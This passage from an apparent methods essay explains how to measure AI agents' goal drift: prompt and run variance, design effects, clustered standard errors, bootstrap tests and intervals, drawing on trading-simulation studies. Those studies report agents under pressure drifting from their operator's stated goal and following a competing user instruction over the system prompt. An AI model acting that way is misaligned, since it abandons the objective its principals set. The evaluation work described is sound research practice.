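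Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 under the weak prompt when the goal was profit. The two extra sentences therefore changed their scores by more than 0.42, the gap between the best and worst models under that prompt.

Pressure may not explain all of the change. All baseline runs used the strong prompt, so a weak-prompt score comes from comparing a pressured agent that had the weak prompt with an unpressured agent that had the strong one. Any clean stocks that an agent with the weak prompt would have bought without pressure therefore count as drift. The test shows that the wording changes the score, but not how much it changes the agent's resistance to pressure.

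Menon and colleagues made this strong prompt more explicit after noticing that some agents described the right goal in their messages but still scored above zero. The strong prompt mentioned only the quarterly budget, so an agent could put all its new money into profitable stocks, keep its old green ones and treat its job as done. The team added one sentence to explain that the budget included earlier investments, which the agent could sell.

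They compared the two prompts in the setup where newer models take over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the drift score over the 10 steps after the takeover. GPT-5-mini changed most: it struggled to follow the goal perfectly with the original prompt but did so consistently with the longer one. The other models scored about the same or slightly lower with the longer prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted marginally more. With 10 runs per prompt, that difference could easily be chance. The added sentence is unusually important in this setup because every model inherits a portfolio full of stocks it should sell.

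Neither test measures how much drift scores vary across reasonable prompts. Each team compared two prompts and wrote the second to make the goal clearer. A neutral rewording might change the scores far less.

### Changes of meaning and changes of format

A change to the prompt affects only format or phrasing if an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would behave the same way under both versions. Arike's strong prompt changes more than that, since it tells the agent to ignore emissions and the weak prompt doesn't. Menon's extra sentence is a borderline case. An agent set on maximum profit would sell its poor stocks without it, but the shorter prompt could be read another way.

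The best-known measurements of format effects come from older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts with a few solved examples changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of up to 30 points from changing the character that separates the examples.

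Newer models are usually less sensitive to small prompt changes, but they are not immune. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing the right answer. For each kind of change, they took the version that lowered a model's score most and averaged the loss over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from typos and similar damage to words but only 0.4 from paraphrases. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

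The same study attributes up to half of a model's variance to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues treat this share as an upper bound because each model answered each version of the prompt only once, so the share also includes ordinary variation between runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models listed uses for plastic bottles, and differences between repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance in 12,000 outputs. An experimenter who tries each prompt once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

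The technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) avoids most of this problem by averaging eight runs for each prompt. The prompts differed in wording, level of detail, position of the question and answer format. For three open-weight models on three benchmarks, the standard deviation between the prompt averages was only 0.3 to 1.9 points. But each average covers a whole benchmark, so prompt effects that differ between questions largely cancel out, as luck did over the 500 coding tasks. Prompt effects could be much larger in a drift experiment with one scenario.

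There is less evidence for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on five paraphrases of each task in two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The paraphrases imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Models differed substantially in how much accuracy they lost, and the latest ones generally did modestly better. The paper divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so a model that improves with paraphrases counts as unaffected.

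In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the tasks were reworded, which is 14 more failures in 160 runs of the same 20 tasks. The rewordings also added irrelevant details and corrections halfway through the task, so the drop can't be attributed to phrasing alone.

It is unclear whether stronger models are less sensitive to the prompt. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same model in two programs, one with a system prompt of 350 characters and the other with 5,602. The prompts changed which tools the agents used, but stronger models were harder to steer. Arike and colleagues, however, found that the strong prompt had a larger relative effect on the more capable models. These results may be compatible, since a capable coding agent may find its own way to fix a bug whatever the prompt recommends,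 while a capable trading agent may respond more to a clear statement of what its employer wants.

### Dividing the variance between prompts and runs

Suppose experimenters draw P prompts from a large set of equivalent wordings and make R independent runs with each. The variance of the overall mean is then

variance of the mean = prompt variance ÷ P + run variance ÷ (P × R).

Prompt variance measures how much the true averages of different prompts differ, and run variance measures how much runs of the same prompt differ. Both add to the error in the overall average. More runs per prompt reduce only the error from run variance, while the error from prompt variance shrinks only with more prompts.

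As an invented illustration, take a prompt standard deviation of 0.10, a run standard deviation of 0.20 and a budget of 20 runs.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.050 |

All three designs use the same number of runs. But experimenters with a single prompt would calculate a standard error of 0.20 ÷ √20 = 0.045 from their runs, instead of 0.110, and believe they had the most precise result of the three. Their 95% interval would contain the average over all prompts only about 60% of the time. With 200 runs of the same prompt, that would fall to about 22%.

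With five prompts, the standard error has to be calculated from the five prompt averages, because runs that share a prompt form a cluster, as the steps of one run do. Having only five averages also raises the multiplier for the standard error to 2.78, so the 95% interval extends about 0.18 to each side of the mean. With twenty prompts and one run each, the interval extends about 0.10 to each side. Because each score then has its own prompt, the ordinary formula for the standard error already includes the variation between prompts and between runs.

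One run per prompt has a drawback, since it can't show how much of the spread comes from the wording. As with environment seeds, that takes repeated runs on each of several prompts. Experimenters can then calculate

prompt variance = variance of the prompt averages − run variance ÷ R.

The subtraction matters because an average of a few runs still varies by chance. In the design with five prompts and four runs each, the prompt averages have an expected variance of 0.02, half of which comes from variation between runs. An estimate from five prompts is also very rough and can be negative. Even so, Messing recommends a small pilot of this kind before the main experiment to find which choices cause most of the variation. For agents, Messing counts a different harness (the program that supplies the system prompt, the tools and the loop) as a different prompt.

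### Intraclass correlation and the choice between new items and repeats

The same division applies to test questions, for which much better measurements exist. Researchers often report it as the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups).

If the intraclass correlation is 1, all runs in a group have the same score, so repeating runs within a group adds no information. If it is 0, the groups have the same true average and their runs differ only by chance. In the invented example, the groups are prompts and the intraclass correlation is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2.

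In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it for agents on GAIA, treating each question as a group. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, attempted every question 64 times. The last column in this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Model and GAIA level | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
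| GPT-4o, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, level 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, level 2 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

An agent whose repeated runs almost never differ could still have a low intraclass correlation if its results also vary little between questions. In the table, GPT-4o has its lowest value on level 3, where its repeated runs varied least, because it failed nearly every question there, which left little variance between questions. Reading a low value as a sign of an inconsistent agent, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, can therefore mislead.

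Using few runs per question also inflates the estimate. For GPT-4o on level 3, it fell steadily from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. The study's formula uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting the run-to-run noise left in them, which is considerable when each average comes from two runs.

For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding questions before repeating any. This follows from the formula for P and R, with questions in place of prompts. The total number of runs fixes the second term, while the first shrinks as those runs are spread over more questions. In the study's example of 400 runs, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 questions run 4 times each than with 10 questions run 40 times each. The example assumes five times as much variance between questions as within them. That is an intraclass correlation of 0.83,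 which is higher than any value in the table, but even at 0.304 the reduction would be 61%.

Repeating runs on the same tasks also has a limited benefit, because it reduces only the variance within tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. Compared with one run per task, unlimited repeats could reduce the variance of the mean by at most 41% at a correlation of 0.59 and 5% at 0.95.

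The rule also works well for scenarios. Using a new environment seed takes no more work than reusing an old one, and both teams that used the trading simulation already changed the seed between runs in the plain pressure setting. The rule is harder to apply to hand-built scenarios, because someone has to write and check each one.

The same algebra applies to prompts, but the GAIA values are weak evidence of how much experimenters would gain from using more prompts. Benchmark authors deliberately choose questions of different difficulty, whereas rewordings of a prompt should be equivalent, so the intraclass correlation is probably lower for rewordings. If the prompt standard deviation in the invented example were 0.02 instead of 0.10, using twenty prompts instead of one would reduce the standard error only from 0.049 to 0.045.

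Researchers also have no complete list of wordings to sample from at random. If a language model writes the paraphrases, the result applies to the kind of paraphrase that model produces. Someone still has to check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, because even one that accidentally permits the competing goal would add the effect of a change in meaning to the estimate of prompt variance.

If experimenters have 20 acceptable prompts and 20 environment seeds, they can give each run its own prompt and seed. Both sources of variation then add less error to the average as the number of runs grows. This is the best way to use a small number of runs when the aim is a single average, but it won't show which prompt or seed causes problems.

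### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A prompt's effect cancels out of a comparison between two models if it changes both scores equally. If a vague sentence in a prompt given to both models raises each drift score by 0.1, the difference between them stays the same. If it raises only one model's score by 0.1, the difference shifts by 0.1, and more runs with the same prompt won't correct that.

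For two models with the same variances and P shared prompts, each with R runs per model, the variance of the difference is

variance of the difference = 2 × model-specific prompt variance ÷ P + 2 × run variance ÷ (P × R).

When two models run on the same prompt, the part of the prompt effect they share cancels out of the difference between them. With the numbers from the illustration and 20 runs per model on one prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.063 if the models share the whole prompt effect and 0.155 if they share none of it. Spreading the 20 runs over 20 prompts would reduce the latter to 0.071. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same kind of split to the paired difference between two models on benchmark questions. Pairing runs by environment seed works similarly.

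The available evidence suggests that prompt changes often affect models differently. Menon's extra sentence helped GPT-5-mini far more than the other models, so the gap between GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash depends on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suited one model only weakly predicted which formats suited another. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single change that preserved the meaning altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, although some of those reversals must come from noise between models with similar scores.

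Changes to a prompt's wording can matter even when their average effect is small. Messing examined a safety benchmark in which three language models judged other models' answers. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. Different wordings made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

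### When one fixed prompt is enough

If a company wants to know how often its trading agent drifts under the system prompt it is about to deploy, it should use that prompt for every run. Other wordings don't matter here, so the right standard error in the illustration is 0.045. The same applies when a team tries to reproduce a published result, or checks whether a new model version behaves worse than the old one in an existing product. One prompt is also enough to show that a model can drift.

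A broader comparison, such as "model A resists pressure better than model B", needs several prompts or an explicit restriction to the prompt used. Publishing the full prompt, as both trading studies did, lets readers judge how much that restriction matters and test other wordings.

It is better to treat prompts that differ in meaning as separate experimental conditions and report results for each. Averaging Arike's weak and strong prompts would give a drift score that describes neither, and a standard deviation across the two would measure how different the team chose to make them. A claim that is supposed to hold for more than one wording also needs varied phrasing within each condition.

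## Standard errors when many steps come from the same run

The standard errors so far used one score per run. Drift experiments usually record a score at every step, so ten runs of 30 steps produce 300 scores. Unless the analysis groups the scores by run, a statistics program will divide their standard deviation by √300. This makes the experiment look several times more precise than it is, because the formula assumes independent scores and drift scores from the same run are not independent.

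### Why scores from one run resemble each other

Part of the dependence comes from cumulative scoring. Arike and colleagues plot drift over time by recomputing their cumulative score at each step, so the value at step 30 includes every purchase that went into the value at step 29. Even if an agent had the same budget each quarter and chose its stocks by a fresh, independent coin flip, the points on its curve would be correlated. The correlation between its running averages after n steps and after N steps, where n is smaller, would be √(n/N), which is 0.98 for steps 29 and 30 and 0.58 for steps 10 and 30.

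Averaging the points of such a curve also gives the early quarters too much weight. The first quarter's purchases affect all 30 points and the last quarter's affect only one, so with equal budgets the first quarter counts about 120 times as much as the last. The final point summarizes the whole run, so it is the better number to use.

Menon and colleagues' score depends on the current portfolio and doesn't accumulate in this way. But quarters without investments repeat the last value, so about 60 of the 300 rows are copies of the row before. Deleting the copies wouldn't make the remaining rows independent, because an agent that buys oil stocks in quarter 5 and never sells them still holds them in quarter 30.

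Steps in a run also depend on each other because the agent reads its own earlier decisions at every step, and no scoring formula can remove this dependence. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing an agent's responses during the instrumental phase with meaningless strings. The agent drifted more afterwards when its history contained more of these strings, which suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history. The team considers this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

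### The design effect

The cost of this dependence follows from a short calculation. Suppose each step's score has variance σ² and any two steps of the same run have correlation ρ (the intraclass correlation, with runs as the groups). The sum of the m scores in a run then has a variance made up of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the run's mean, and dividing by the number of runs k gives the variance of the overall mean:

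variance of the overall mean = σ² ÷ (k × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance for k × m independent scores. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. With 30 steps per run and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 steps from 10 runs then carry as much information as 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19, independent scores. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of √15.5, or about 3.9.

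| Correlation between steps of a run | Design effect | Independent scores that 10 runs of 30 steps are worth | Factor by which the naive standard error is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 11 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 5.5 |

Making runs longer helps little if the correlation ρ between steps in a run stays at 0.5, because one run is then never worth more than 1/ρ = 2 independent scores. Extending all ten runs from 30 to 90 steps raises the total from the equivalent of 19.4 independent scores to 19.8, while adding four more 30-step runs raises it to 27.

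Even a weak correlation within clusters can make naive standard errors much too small when the clusters are large. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe a study of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 American states. After accounting for other influences, the correlation between people in the same state was only 0.032. With an average of 387 people per state, the design effect was 13.3 for any variable measured at state level, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the naive ones. Similarly, a correlation of 0.03 would give a design effect of 16 in runs of 500 steps.

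In real drift data, nearby steps are probably more alike than distant ones. The formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of steps and the variance is the same at every step. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighboring steps, 0.9² between steps two apart, and so on. Over 30 steps, the average correlation is 0.42 and the design effect is 13.3. Using 0.9 as ρ would give 27.1, about twice the correct value.

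Unequal run lengths increase the design effect. Cameron and Miller approximate this by replacing m − 1 with the average length minus one, plus the variance of the lengths divided by their average. If five runs have 10 steps and five have 50, the average length is still 30, but the design effect at ρ = 0.5 rises from 15.5 to 22.2.

### The clustered standard error by hand

Analysts don't have to estimate ρ to correct the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about the same text. With runs as the groups and steps as the questions, it reads

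clustered standard error = √[ SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of cross products ],

where SE is the naive standard error and n the total number of steps in all runs. A cross product takes two different steps of the same run, subtracts the overall mean from both scores and multiplies the results. The sum includes every such pair in both orders, and never combines steps from different runs.

If two steps of a run are both above the overall mean, or both below it, their cross product is positive and increases the standard error. If steps of the same run are uncorrelated, the cross products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the naive one. The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a run, including one that weakens as steps get further apart.

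This invented example has four runs of three steps, with an overall mean of 0.4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Run mean | Squared deviations from 0.4, summed | Cross products, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Run B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Run C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Run D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
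| Total | | | | | 0.86 | 1.48 |

Run A's deviations are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Their pairwise products are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, which add up to 0.26, or 0.52 counting each pair in both orders. The naive squared standard error is 0.86 ÷ (11 × 12) = 0.0065, so the naive standard error is 0.081. Across all runs, the cross products add 1.48 ÷ 12² = 0.0103 to the squared standard error, which raises the standard error to √0.0168 = 0.130.

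Calculating the standard error from the run means alone is simpler and gives almost the same answer. The four run means are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.294, so their standard error is 0.294 ÷ √4 = 0.147. The two methods agree closely because the squares and cross products of the deviations within a run add up to the square of the run's summed deviations. When runs have equal length, that summed deviation depends only on the run's mean. The clustered standard error is then about √((k − 1)/k) times the standard error of the run means, where k is the number of runs. It is 12% smaller here, 5% smaller with ten runs and 2.5% smaller with twenty.

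For runs of equal length, the clustered formula adds no information beyond the run means, and the standard error it gives is slightly too small. It was designed for benchmarks with hundreds of groups, where this shortfall is negligible and the correction for clustering can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

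### Two formulas in one paper

The agent study by Mustahsan and colleagues contains both the naive approach and a correct one. There the questions are the clusters and the repeated attempts at a question take the place of steps. In its recommendations on confidence intervals, the paper first gives

standard error = √[ accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (questions × attempts) ],

which is correct only if all attempts are independent. A few paragraphs later it gives the formula already used for prompts and runs, which separates the variance between questions from the variance within them.

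The difference is large in the paper's data. GPT-5 with web search made 64 attempts at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining information from several documents, and answered 77.31% correctly. The first formula treats these as 3,200 independent attempts and gives a standard error of 0.74 percentage points and a 95% interval of 75.9% to 78.8%. The published interval is 5.8 times as wide, from 68.86% to 85.77%.

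The published interval is better than the naive one, and it matches a calculation from the 50 question averages. With 64 attempts per question and the reported intraclass correlation of 0.496, the design effect is about 32, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 5.7. This explains most of the difference between the two intervals, and the t distribution explains the rest.

The standard error approaches zero under the first formula as the number of attempts at the same 50 questions grows, but under the second it cannot fall below √(0.088 ÷ 50), or 4.2 points, where 0.088 is the variance between questions.

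The first formula is also unsuitable for a reader who cares only about these 50 questions. The variance between questions is then irrelevant, and the variance within them gives a standard error of about 0.53 points. The naive 0.74 is too large for this fixed set and far too small for questions of this kind in general. In a drift study, the fixed set would be the ten runs that already happened, and an interval for those runs alone would not be useful.

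### What goes wrong with three to ten runs

Grouping the steps by run solves the largest problem, but with only a few runs the intervals are still too narrow. The clustered standard error is biased low because it measures deviations from a mean estimated from those same runs, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few runs. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals would contain the true mean if the run means were normally distributed.

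| Runs | Unbiased standard error, multiplier 1.96 | Clustered formula, multiplier 1.96 | Multiplier that gives 95% with the unbiased standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 88% | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 2.26 |

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, tested several methods on simulated data with 30 observations per cluster. They used each method to test a claim that was true by construction at the 5% level, so a valid method should reject it in 5% of the simulations. In the main design, the variable of interest varied both between and within clusters. In a variation with ten clusters, it was constant within each cluster. This variation is closer to a comparison of two language models, where every step of a run belongs to the same model, although the simulated variable could take any value,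 not just two.

| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 10 clusters, one value per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observations treated as independent | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| Clustered standard error, cutoff 1.96 | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Jackknife-corrected clustered standard error (CR3), cutoff 1.96 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Redrawing whole clusters (pairs bootstrap-t) | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
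| Wild cluster bootstrap-t | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The top row doesn't improve with more clusters, because its error comes from the number of observations in each cluster. Doing more runs would therefore not protect a team that treats steps as independent. In the last column, this mistake produces a false finding 77% of the time. The ordinary clustered standard error is far better, but with five or ten clusters it still rejects two to four times as often as it should.

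### Corrections that work with few runs

The simplest remedy is to average each run and treat the averages as the data, using the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of runs. For the four invented runs, the multiplier is 3.18 and the 95% interval is 0.4 ± 0.47. The naive calculation with 1.96 would have given ± 0.16. The wider interval reaches below zero, which no drift score can do, so the bell curve is a poor fit for data like these. But the interval's width fairly reflects how little can be learned from four runs.

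This method is exact for any number of runs if the run means follow a bell curve with the same variance. Cameron and Miller report a result by Ibragimov and Müller that relaxes the equal-variance condition. If some clusters (here, runs) are noisier than others, the usual 5% test gives false positives less than 5% of the time. The result still requires each cluster's average to be roughly bell-shaped, which normally follows from averaging many observations. Averaging thirty nearly identical steps doesn't have that effect. For example, if an agent either drifts at once or never drifts, its run means are close to 0 or 1 however many steps each run contains.

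Statisticians have also developed corrected versions of the clustered standard error, including CR2 and CR3. CR2 enlarges each cluster's deviations to offset the bias. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) explains that this makes the estimate exactly unbiased if the assumed model of the errors is correct. CR3 recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn. For a simple mean over runs of equal length, both reproduce the standard error of the run means, which is 0.147 in the example.

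CR2 is useful when runs differ in length or the analysis includes other variables. It needs its own degrees of freedom, which can be much lower than the number of clusters. Cameron and Miller report simulations by Imbens and Kolesár with five and ten clusters, in which CR2 with adjusted degrees of freedom came closest to the intended error rate. They also describe a way to calculate how many equal clusters an unequal set is equivalent to. In job-risk data, 211 industries of very different sizes were equivalent to 19 equal clusters. By the same measure, ten runs, five with 10 steps and five with 50, are equivalent to only 5.4 equal runs if the steps within each run are perfectly correlated and every step has the same weight.

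The wild cluster bootstrap, the best method in the simulations, generates artificial data in which the claim under test is true. To test whether two models have the same mean drift, an analyst would

1. subtract the common mean from all scores,
2. flip a coin for each run and, on tails, reverse the signs of all its deviations together,
3. add the common mean back and recalculate the difference between the models, divided by its clustered standard error,
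4. repeat this many times and count how often the artificial result is at least as extreme as the real one.

That share is the p-value. Because all steps of a run change sign together, the artificial data keep the dependence within runs.

With very few runs, there are too few combinations of coin flips to produce a small p-value. Five runs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but reversing every sign only mirrors the result, so a two-sided test has 16 distinct values. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a test of one model's mean can't reach the 5% level whatever the data. With six runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. Cameron and Miller recommend replacing the coin with a choice among six weights when there are fewer than ten clusters. This produces more distinct values but adds no information about the agent.

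Later work largely supports the wild cluster bootstrap for small samples. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), it can work remarkably well even with very few clusters, but gets worse as clusters become more unequal. It can also fail badly when one side of a comparison has very few clusters, such as two runs of an expensive model against twenty of a cheap one. It then usually misses real differences, whereas most other methods find false ones. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) proposes new variants of the bootstrap and a faster way to compute CR3. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) applies a different correction to three published datasets. When clusters are few, the corrected results can differ substantially from those of the standard test, but they generally agree with those of the wild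 cluster bootstrap.

A permutation test is easier to explain and works well for comparing two models. The analyst averages each run, shuffles the model labels among the runs, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With five runs per model, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per model, there are only 20 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.10. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that without a real difference the two models' runs would have the same distribution, including the same spread. The analyst has to shuffle whole runs, because shuffling single steps would again treat steps from the same run as independent.

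For five to ten runs of equal length, the sensible default for estimating a mean is to average each run and compute a t interval from those averages. A permutation test is a good check on a comparison. CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap are worth the extra work mainly when a single number can't fairly summarize each run. With three runs, the t interval is valid for normally distributed data, but its multiplier of 4.30 often makes it too wide to be useful.

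### When to analyze single steps

When runs differ in length, an analyst has to choose between averaging over runs, which describes a typical run, and averaging over steps, which describes a typical step. If a run of 10 steps has a mean score of 0.8 and a run of 50 steps has 0.2, the average over runs is 0.5 and the average over steps is 0.3. The two averages differ systematically if drift itself shortens runs, for example because a drifting agent goes bankrupt. Averaging over steps requires clustered standard errors with a correction for few clusters.

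An average over the whole run also hides any trend. The four runs in the invented table have very different levels, but each run's score rises by 0.1 per step, which the run means don't show. The analyst can fit a straight line to each run and treat the slopes as the data, using the t distribution as before. This often gives a precise estimate of the trend even when the mean is uncertain, because constant differences between runs don't affect the slopes.

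Step-level analysis is most useful for conditions that change within a run, such as whether a pension fund complained in that quarter. Comparing quarters with and without complaints in the same run removes the run's general level. Cameron and Miller give the design effect for this case as

1 + (m − 1) × ρ of the condition × ρ of the scores,

where the first correlation measures how alike the steps of a run are in the condition. If complaints arrive independently in each quarter, it is zero and the naive standard error is about right. The simulations by Cameron and colleagues confirm this: when the variable of interest was unrelated from one observation to the next, treating all observations as independent led to 5.4% false rejections. If complaints come in phases and have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect for 30 steps and a score correlation of 0.5 is 3.9. The comparison also assumes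 that a complaint affects only the quarter in which it arrives. This is doubtful for an agent that keeps old emails in its context and old stocks in its portfolio.

A random-effects model handles all these cases by giving each run its own level and estimating how much the levels vary. It can be more precise than simpler methods, but Cameron and Miller warn that its standard errors are valid only if it describes the correlation within clusters correctly. The basic version assumes that any two steps in a run are equally correlated, which is unlikely to be true for either trading score. With five runs, the variation between runs also has to be estimated from just five levels, however many steps each run has.

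### Bands around a drift curve

Menon and colleagues draw a one-standard-error band around the average drift score. At each step, the band uses one value per run, so the dependence between steps doesn't make it too narrow at that step. But the band is pointwise, so its coverage applies to one step at a time. Even if it were widened to a 95% interval at each step, it would contain the whole true curve less than 95% of the time.

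The probability that a pointwise 95% band contains the entire curve depends on the correlation between steps. For 30 steps, it would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%, if the steps were independent and 95% if they were perfectly correlated. For drift curves, it is somewhere in between.

This matters when readers scan a plot for the first step at which two models separate, because they are in effect making 30 comparisons and reporting the most striking one. A long gap between the curves is also weaker evidence than it looks. If one of a model's runs happened to buy the wrong stocks early and keep them, the model's average will stay high for many steps, so twelve consecutive steps with separate bands may all reflect that one run.

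A band for the whole curve has to be wider. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 30 steps, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for any pattern of correlation as long as each step's interval is valid. With ten runs, the multiplier rises from 2.26 to about 4.4, making the band nearly twice as wide. This is wider than necessary if the steps are strongly correlated. The band also depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, since ten runs provide little evidence about such extreme values.

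It is usually better to decide before the experiment which part of the curve matters. A single number, such as the score at step 30 or the average over the last ten steps, needs no correction for multiple steps. With ten runs, three chosen steps need a standard error multiplier of about 2.9. The paper can still include the full curve to show how drift develops, preferably with a thin line for each run so readers can see whether one run accounts for a gap.

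No multiplier can widen the error band when the runs don't differ at all. In the plain pressure setting, Menon and colleagues found zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations, in every model except GPT-4o-mini. At a step where all ten runs score exactly 0, the standard deviation is 0 and the band has no width, although an eleventh run could still drift.

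## Intervals for average drift and for the share of runs that drift

The error bars in many drift papers are too narrow for five or ten runs, even when they are not zero. The methods below avoid the problem of correlated steps by using one number per run, such as its average score.

### One standard error or a 95% interval

The five invented runs from the beginning had drift scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.085. An experimenter could draw any of these three ranges around that mean:

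| Range | Result for the five runs | How often it contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1 standard error | 0.31 to 0.49 | 63% |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.23 to 0.57 | 88% |
| t interval (mean ± 2.78 standard errors) | 0.16 to 0.64 | 95% |

The percentages assume normally distributed scores. The first figure would be 68% if the experimenter knew the true standard deviation. It falls to 58% when the standard deviation is estimated from three runs. In a plot of ten models with five runs each, about four of the ten bands would miss the true mean.

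When AI labs show error bars, they almost always plot standard errors, often without a label. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that readers treat these bars as nearly certain to contain the true value. Arawjo suggests roughly doubling the bars to get a 95% interval, but notes that this works poorly with fewer than about 30 observations.

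### Scores near 0 or 1

The t interval assumes that a sample's mean and standard deviation are independent, which is true when the scores follow a bell curve. If every score is 0 or 1, however, the mean determines the standard deviation.

Suppose a model drifts fully (a score of 1) in 20% of its runs and not at all (a score of 0) in the others. In 33% of five-run experiments, all five scores are 0, and the t interval is 0 to 0. If one run drifts, the interval is −0.36 to 0.76, although drift scores can't be negative. Across all five-run experiments, the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean of 0.2 only 67% of the time.

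For scores spread out between 0 and 1, experimenters can keep the limits within that range by calculating the t interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back. One version of this method gives 0.09 to 0.82 for the four invented runs whose interval was 0.4 ± 0.47. The method doesn't help if every run scores 0, because the standard deviation is still zero.

If most scores are close to 0 or 1, counting the drifting runs is better. Their share is then almost the same as the mean score, and some interval methods are designed for shares.

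Menon and colleagues counted runs in two of their tests. In the goal-reversal test, an agent traded for 15 steps with the goal of maximizing profit. The team then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions, without sending a message about the change, and the agent continued for 10 steps. A run counted as adopting the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal over those 10 steps was above 0.8. The team chose a yes-or-no measure because agents almost always followed one of the two goals perfectly.

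In the instruction-conflict test, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message directly after it asked for low emissions. A run counted as following the system prompt if its average drift from the profit goal over 10 steps was below 0.2. This threshold allows for agents that recognize the right goal but pursue it imperfectly. It is equally strict for both goals, because in this simulation a drift of 0.8 from the profit goal is a drift of 0.2 from the emissions goal.

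### How the threshold changes the result

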